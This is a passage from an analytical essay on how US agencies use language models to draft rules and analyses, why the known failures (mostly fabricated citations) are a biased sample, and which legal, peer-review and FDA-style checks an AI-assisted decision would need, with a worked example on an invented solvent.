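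One employee also remembered the presenter calling most of the text in such documents' preambles "word salad". An agency uses the preamble to explain its decision, though the text can be long and repetitive. EPA used the preamble to its arsenic rule to explain why it had abandoned a limit of 5 micrograms for one of 10. The false citations at HHS were also in explanatory text, and an official who considers such text filler is unlikely to check it closely.

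Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told a meeting in January that "we don't even need a very good rule on XYZ", according to notes that ProPublica reviewed. "We want good enough," he added. Accepting imperfect rules can be sensible, because an agency that perfects every document will delay useful ones. But how good a rule needs to be depends on how much harm a mistake would do, so a rule on pipeline pressure needs more work than one that corrects an office's address. Zerzan also spoke of "flooding the zone", which suggests that he cared more about the number of rules than about sorting them by risk.

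Zerzan wanted a draft ready for White House review within 30 days of the initial idea, and said that writing one with Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. That would leave nearly all of the 30 days for checking, if staff used the time that way. The presenter expected Gemini to do 80% to 90% of the writing and employees to correct its mistakes. One employee described the future job as proofreading.

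Proofreading works well for errors visible on the page, such as a wrong date or a missing clause, but badly for omissions. A rule writer who knows the case law may notice that a draft ignores an important court decision, but a less experienced colleague will see no sign of it in the text. Employees objected that rulemaking requires this kind of expertise and that mistakes could lead to lawsuits, injuries or deaths. Mike Horton, formerly the department's acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having "a high school intern" write the rules. The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees in a year, including more than 100 lawyers, which left fewer people to catch errors.

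The time savings may also be smaller than the presenter implied, because writing is only part of the work. If writing takes 30% of the staff time on a rule and Gemini does 90% of the writing, the department saves 27% of that staff time, minus the time it spends checking the draft. For its arsenic rule, EPA also had to commission a scientific review, estimate treatment costs and answer public comments.

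Researchers who study government use of AI gave ProPublica mixed opinions. Some thought a model could save time as a closely supervised research assistant. By the time of the report, the Department of Transportation had used AI to draft a still-unpublished Federal Aviation Administration rule. The report shows that senior officials were willing to accept lower quality in return for speed, but it does not identify an error in any rule that took effect.

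### Drafts that cost other people time

Lawyers in the US House of Representatives' Office of Legislative Counsel help members turn their proposals into legislation. *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* (Moon, 2026) cites a Politico report that these lawyers are swamped with AI-generated bills full of errors.

Mistakes are better found here than in a courtroom, because specialists see the drafts early, when a mistake takes only time to fix. But the person who saves time by using the model doesn't have to fix the draft. If a member's assistant saves three hours and a House lawyer then spends five hours on repairs, Congress loses two hours, but the assistant still has a reason to do it again. Ascher's advice to avoid a model when checking its work takes as long as doing the work is therefore hard to enforce unless the time spent checking also counts against whoever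 requests the draft.

### When a model helps to make the choice

Officials can also use a model to sort cases or recommend decisions, and there may then be no citation to check. In May 2026 Colleen McMahon, a judge in New York, blocked the termination of roughly $100 million in humanities grants. Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Slammed by Judge for AI Use in Cutting $100 Million* (2026) reports that the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting project of the Trump administration, had used ChatGPT to help decide which grants to cut. McMahon criticised that use, and also found that the government had acted unconstitutionally and that the project's officials had no authority to direct the cuts. The terminations would therefore have been unlawful even if ChatGPT had assessed every grant correctly.

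Errors in this kind of work are much harder to demonstrate than a missing article. Suppose a model reads a one-paragraph summary of a project on the history of a mining town and marks it as low priority. To show that the rating is wrong, someone has to read the full application, establish the agency's priorities at the time and argue that the project met them, and another reader might still disagree. If the agency keeps only a list of cancelled grants, outsiders may never learn that a model was involved.

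### Why the known cases are a biased sample

Most failures that reach the news involve invented sources. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes five cases in which AI fabrications embarrassed governments, including one in South Africa. Fabrication is also the easiest failure to prove, so these cases don't show that it is the main way models go wrong in policy work.

A made-up example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose agencies use models to help produce 1,000 analyses. Twenty contain an invented citation, and 100 others contain a plausible but wrong judgment, such as a poor choice of risk curve. Outsiders discover half of the invented citations but only 2% of the wrong judgments.

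| Type of error | Analyses affected | Cases discovered |
|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | 20 | 10 |
| Wrong judgment | 100 | 2 |

Ten of the twelve known failures would be invented citations, even though wrong judgments were five times as common. An agency that designed its checks around the known failures would put most of its effort into the less common problem.

Whether errors are found also depends on who is looking for them. The HHS citations came to light within about three weeks because the plaintiffs had lost grants and hired lawyers. An arsenic limit would get similar attention from water companies and environmental groups. The same errors could go unnoticed for years in a technical rule that slightly harms a million people, none of whom loses enough to sue.

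Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these reports, because the number of documents governments have produced with models is unknown. Five known failures could come from 50 documents or 50,000. A rise in reports from one year to the next could mean that governments are using models more carelessly, or just more often.

Successes are even less visible. ProPublica notes that federal agencies have used AI for years to translate documents, analyse data and sort public comments, but newspapers do not report accurate translations. To document that a model's policy analysis was sound, an agency would have to repeat the analysis without the model, compare the two and publish the result. An agency that adopted the model to save work has little reason to do this.

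People also make serious mistakes without AI. EPA made its clerical errors in the arsenic analysis two decades before it could have used a chatbot. To find out whether models make policy work worse, an agency would have to compare error rates in similar documents written with and without them.

An agency could get such figures by recording every analysis that used a model, choosing 100 at random and having specialists recheck them thoroughly. If the specialists found serious errors in eight, the true rate would probably be between 4% and 15%. For comparison, they could do the same with 100 analyses written without a model. The count would include errors that no lawyer or journalist had a reason to look for, but the specialists would still miss some wrong judgments, and the rate would be only an average over past work.

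## What official procedures require before an analysis may support a decision

An agency can audit its past analyses to learn how often they were wrong. Before making a new decision, American agencies must also follow procedures that are older than language models. Courts require them to give reasons, and the White House budget office requires scientific review. The US drug regulator has proposed a way to match the evidence for an AI system to the harm a mistake could do. An agency can do all of this without proving that its answer is right.

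### Reasons that a court will accept

The leading American case is about seat belts. In 1977 the Transportation Department ordered carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts, which work without the occupant doing anything. Its safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimated that these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year and expected 60% of new cars to have airbags. By 1981 carmakers were planning automatic belts for about 99% of new cars, and people could easily detach most of those belts for good. NHTSA decided it could no longer predict much benefit from the requirement, which would cost about $1 billion, and withdrew it.

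The Supreme Court found that NHTSA had not justified the withdrawal. White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, wrote for the Court that an agency must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts it found led to its choice. A rule normally fails if the agency

- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider,
- ignored an important aspect of the problem,
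- gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence before it, or
- reached a conclusion too implausible to be a difference of opinion or a product of expertise.

NHTSA lost partly because it had never considered requiring airbags alone. The Court also found that NHTSA had relied on a factual finding inconsistent with the evidence (Pierce, 2026). Four justices, dissenting in part, thought a new administration could reasonably reappraise a rule's costs and benefits.

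This test is narrow because judges may not replace the agency's judgment with their own or supply reasons that the agency did not give. A court can therefore uphold a wrong answer or reject a right one. In January 2001, EPA explained its estimate of the cancer risk from arsenic, and a court might well have accepted that explanation, although the National Research Council revised the risk upwards later that year. If EPA had chosen the best possible limit but given no reason except a model's score of 90%, it would probably have lost, because the score does not connect any fact about arsenic to a limit of 10 parts per billion.

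Language models may also make the test easier to pass without good analysis. A model can write equally plausible arguments for limits of 5, 10 and 20. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, Broughel (2026) warns that AI may give agencies better-looking justifications instead of better decisions unless reforms hold agencies accountable for outcomes. Judges can still reject an argument that contradicts the evidence, but they depend on the agency's opponents to find the contradiction.

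### The legal risks of using AI to make rules

Former federal officials warn that courts may overturn rules that agencies make with the help of AI, according to a Bloomberg report excerpted in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). Governing for Impact argues on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, that rules would be especially vulnerable if a model wrote them and people barely reviewed them.

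Several agencies are using or testing AI to manage public comments. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a tool that classifies each comment as supporting a proposed rule, opposing it or neutral. A tool like this might have filed the Alaskan environmental department's comment on the arsenic rule under "opposes" and missed its point about the uncounted water systems. If EPA had then failed to address the comment, a court could have found that the agency had ignored an important aspect of the problem.

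The Bloomberg report also cites Hans van Oostrom, who directs an AI centre at the University of Florida, as saying that people generally cannot understand how current AI systems reach their conclusions. This matters most if the agency's explanation depends on the model's conclusion, for example, that none of 1,100 comments raised a serious problem.

People who object to the use of AI itself may find it hard to sue. Bridget Dooling, a law professor who once worked in the White House office that reviews regulations (Government Executive, 2025), points out that agencies do not reveal which rules they drafted with AI, and that readers may not be able to tell (abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog, *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026). Courts also normally presume that officials have done their jobs properly. Challengers probably have a better chance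 with errors they can see, as in the case about teen pregnancy grants.

Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) argue in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that agencies shield their decisions from oversight if they create no records of their dealings with AI. Another post on Notice & Comment argues that agencies and courts also need to know how a model was trained, so that they can start to assess whether it was exposed to improper factors, and that federal purchasing rules are a major obstacle. But the prompts and replies would usually be more informative than details of the training, because a judge who learned that a model was trained on industry brochures about arsenic would still not know whether they affected its answer.

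### Outside review of the science

Courts leave most scientific judgments to agencies, so someone else has to check those judgments first. The White House Office of Management and Budget set minimum standards for this across the government in its *Final Information Quality Bulletin for Peer Review* (2005). Before an agency publishes scientific information that will have a clear and substantial effect on important policies, specialists who did not help produce it must review it.

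OMB generally expects reviewers to come from outside the agency, but it requires this only for "highly influential" assessments. These include assessments that could have an impact of more than $500 million in a year, and any that are novel, controversial or precedent-setting. The arsenic analysis was older than the bulletin, but it would probably have qualified as controversial, even though the limit of 10 cost only about $180 million a year. For a highly influential assessment, the agency must give reviewers the key studies, data and models, and publish the reviewers' names and report along with its own response.

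The bulletin covers information an agency takes from outsiders, such as consultants, and publishes as a basis for its own findings. By the same logic, a cancer estimate from a language model would need review once the agency adopted it. But the bulletin does not cover information an agency uses only internally, so an official could read a model's estimate and privately settle on a limit without triggering a review of the estimate.

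OMB also separates science from policy. Reviewers may advise on whether a judgment drawn from the evidence is reasonable, but not on how much uncertainty is acceptable or how much caution to build in. Ideally they review the data and methods before the agency announces its options, because the agency may later become attached to one of them. Public comments are no substitute for peer review, since the people who know most about a subject may not send any. Publication in a journal also does not prove that a study has had enough review.

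### The drug regulator's framework

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed a procedure specifically for AI. Its *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is nonbinding guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. In July 2026, a government database still listed it as a draft. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that turnover among senior staff has made the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain. A search for a final version should also include "super intelligence", the term that FDA (2026) now uses for AI under an executive order.

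The framework has seven steps. First, the company defines the question it wants to answer. Second, it defines the context of use, which is the model's exact role and the other evidence the company will use. Third, it assesses the model risk, which is the possibility that the model's output will lead to a wrong decision that causes harm. This risk combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequence of getting the decision wrong. The FDA illustrates these steps with two hypothetical drugs.

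| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which trial participants can safely go home after a dose? | Do the vials contain the right amount? |
| Context of use | The model alone decides | The model inspects every vial, and staff measure a sample from each batch |
| Influence of the model | High | Low |
| Consequence of an error | High: a life-threatening reaction away from proper care | High: patients may get the wrong dose |
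| Model risk | High | Medium |

The consequence rating depends only on the decision, so the company can't lower it by using the model differently. But the company can lower the model's influence by adding independent evidence, as the manufacturer of Drug B does.

In the fourth step, the company plans how to show that the model is credible for this use. The plan describes the model, the data used to develop it and the tests it must pass. Riskier uses require stricter criteria and a more detailed plan. The company then carries out the plan, documents the results and any departures from it, and decides whether the model is adequate for the intended use.

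An official could apply the first three steps to arsenic almost unchanged. If the model's number becomes the limit, the model's influence and the consequence of an error are both high. If staff use the model only to look for studies they may have missed, a bad limit would be just as harmful, but the model would have less influence. The rating should reflect how staff actually use the model. If the toxicologist read the model's estimate before forming a view, the model has more influence than its official role as a second opinion implies.

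The fourth step is harder to apply. In both FDA examples, the company can test the model on cases with known outcomes, because it has records from earlier trials and can measure the liquid in a vial. For arsenic, an agency would have to plan a separate check for each part of the answer.

### Guidance written for language models

*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* covers control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. Under these principles, staff should decide what to use a model for and keep the ability to work without it. They should treat its output as unverified until they have checked it against original sources, and name a person responsible for each decision it contributed to. They should look for people and views that its output leaves out, such as households on very small water systems. They should also disclose more about a model's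 use when it shaped a policy's substance than when it only corrected the grammar. These duties are sensible, but the guide does not explain how to tell whether an answer is good enough to use.

In *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, guidelines from the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Helming and Marsh give more detail about what to check. In their example, an official asks a chatbot for the best way to reduce traffic congestion, and it recommends charging drivers. When the official asks about limiting costs for low-income commuters, the chatbot recommends more public transport. Both answers are factually defensible, so a fact-check would not reveal that the wording of the question determined which policy the chatbot recommended.

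Helming and Marsh want one person to be responsible for how the team uses the chatbot and another to check that use. In their example, the responsible official lists the interested groups and main trade-offs before opening the chatbot, so the checker can see what changed afterwards. The official also runs swap tests, which change only the concern or audience stated in the prompt. For an arsenic limit, staff could ask for advice once on behalf of a water company and once on behalf of a patients' group. If the recommended limit is 20 for the company but 5 for the patients' group, the model's value judgments depend on who is asking. The checker sends back any work that lacks a record of the prompts, the checks and the resulting changes.

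In a 2025 pilot in Singapore, the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of a government agency, matched 17 organisations with 16 specialist firms to test their AI applications. Only five of the 17 projects used any benchmarking, and the testers rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks except to check for unsafe content. Tests designed for the particular application were more common, but 13 projects had trouble finding or creating suitable test data. Many projects needed 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks.

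One of the applications summarises medical reports at Changi General Hospital and recommends follow-up care. The testers checked its final recommendations, the facts it extracted, and whether those facts led to the recommendations under the medical guidelines. The foundation warns that an average quality score can hide a decisive mistake, such as the wrong number of polyps in a colonoscopy report.

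The foundation did not ask for the test results, so the pilot does not show how well these methods predict failures. A guest article in the pilot's report also wrongly claims that about 10,000 prompts are enough to catch, with 99.99% confidence, a failure that happens once in 10,000 times. The chance of seeing such a failure in 10,000 independent tries is only about 63%. Anyone planning similar tests would need about 92,000 tries for 99.99% confidence.

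### A worked example

Suppose inspectors find veltrane, an invented industrial solvent, in drinking water. No country has a limit for it. The law is the same as for arsenic, and the strictest feasible limit is 2 micrograms per litre. The agency asks a model for a recommendation, and it answers 4. Staff then ask for the figures behind the answer:

- 3.5 million people drink water that contains 14 micrograms per litre.
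- Each microgram per litre causes 2 extra cancers per 100,000 people over a 70-year lifetime.
- Preventing a cancer is worth $6 million.
- Treating the water to reach 4 micrograms costs $45 million a year.

A limit of 4 would lower the concentration by 10 micrograms per litre, so the number of cancers prevented each year is

*3.5 million × 10 × (2 / 100,000) / 70 = 10*

Staff also ask for the figures for a looser and a stricter limit.

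| Limit (micrograms per litre) | Cancers prevented per year | Benefit ($ million a year) | Cost ($ million a year) | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 36 | 24 | 12 |
| 4 | 10 | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| 2 | 12 | 72 | 80 | −8 |

Before checking these figures, staff calculate how wrong each one would have to be to change the recommendation. Lowering the limit from 8 to 4 prevents four more cancers, a benefit worth $24 million, and costs another $21 million. This assumes a risk of 2 cancers per 100,000. If the risk is below 1.75, the extra benefit is less than the extra cost, and 8 is the better limit. If the risk is above about 5.8, the better limit is 2. Staff calculate the thresholds for the other figures in the same way.

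| Part of the answer | Check | Result that would sink the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| The law lets the agency weigh extra costs against extra benefits | A lawyer reads the current statute and court rulings | The agency may not consider costs, so the limit must be 2 |
| The cited studies support the figures | Staff open every source, and a toxicologist reads those behind the risk estimate | The evidence does not support the risk estimate |
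| 3.5 million people are exposed | Staff consult state records and test a random sample of water systems | Fewer than about 3.1 million people |
| The risk is 2 per 100,000 for each microgram per litre | Two toxicologists make their own estimates before seeing the model's, and an outside panel reviews them | Below 1.75 or above about 5.8 |
| Going from 8 to 4 costs another $21 million | An engineer prices treatment for a sample of water systems | More than $24 million |
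| Preventing a cancer is worth $6 million | None, because officials have to choose the value | Officials choose less than $5.25 million or more than $17.5 million |

The legal check can affect the scientific one. If the law requires the agency to compare total costs with total benefits, the agency could justify a limit of 2 once the risk exceeded about 2.2 per 100,000. The toxicologists would then need to estimate the risk much more precisely.

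Each threshold in the table assumes that the other figures are right. Suppose the number of people exposed and the risk are both 5% lower than the model estimated, and the extra cost is 5% higher. Each figure is within its own threshold, but the extra benefit falls to $21.7 million and the extra cost rises to $22.1 million, so 8 becomes the better limit. Staff therefore have to repeat the whole calculation with the corrected figures.

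### What the checks leave officials to decide

Suppose the lawyer confirms the model's reading of the law. Staff find that one cited study does not exist, but none of the figures depends on it. State records show that 3.3 million people are exposed, and the engineer estimates the extra cost at $23 million. The toxicologists' best estimate of the risk is 2.1 per 100,000, although the outside panel considers values from 1.5 to 4 plausible.

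| Risk per 100,000 | Extra benefit of 4 over 8 ($ million a year) | Extra cost | Better limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 17.0 | 23 | 8 |
| 2.1 | 23.8 | 23 | 4, narrowly |
| 4 | 45.3 | 23 | 4 |

The agency now has a defensible case for choosing 4, although the checks have not shown that 4 is correct. Choosing 4 instead of 8 wastes about $6 million a year if the true risk is 1.5, while choosing 8 instead of 4 loses about $22 million a year if the true risk is 4. If these were the only two possible risks, 4 would be the better choice unless a risk of 1.5 were almost four times as likely as a risk of 4. The agency can make this argument with its own figures and no longer needs the model's.

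Officials still have to decide how much to spend to prevent a cancer, whether to be more cautious than this calculation suggests, whether households on small water systems should pay far more than others, and whether to wait for a better study. Another official could accept every scientific finding and still choose a limit of 8. Whichever limit they choose, a named official should sign the decision and explain why the agency rejected the other two, since NHTSA lost in court partly for ignoring an alternative. The file should include the prompts, the model's answers and the results of every check, including the invented study.

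### The cost, and the loss of speed

If the checks take 600 hours of staff time at $100 an hour and the outside panel costs $240,000, the total is $300,000, less than the cost of treating the water for three days. A six-month delay would cost much more, about $7.5 million, because by the model's figures the benefits of a limit of 4 exceed its costs by $15 million a year. Staff can shorten the review by running the longer checks at the same time. They should start with the law and the cited sources, which may take only a few days to check and could show that the recommendation is unsound.

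This process takes months even when a model gives an answer in minutes, but most of the delay would exist without the model. The agency would have to count the people exposed, estimate the cost of treatment and arrange outside review even if one of its own scientists had proposed a limit of 4. The model can still save time on searching, drafting and calculating thresholds. Explaining a decision poorly can also prolong the process. The Transportation Department formally proposed its rule on airbags and automatic belts in 1969. By the time the Supreme Court ruled in 1983, the government had issued about 60 notices on the subject, and the matter had to go back to NHTSA.

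The objection is more convincing for minor or urgent decisions. FDA's framework calls for less evidence when the risk is lower, and an agency could skip most of these checks when it uses a model to schedule public meetings. OMB exempts time-sensitive health and safety decisions from its peer review rules so that review does not delay urgent findings. If a spill put 1,000 micrograms of veltrane per litre into a town's water, the agency should tell people to stop drinking it that day and work out a permanent limit later.
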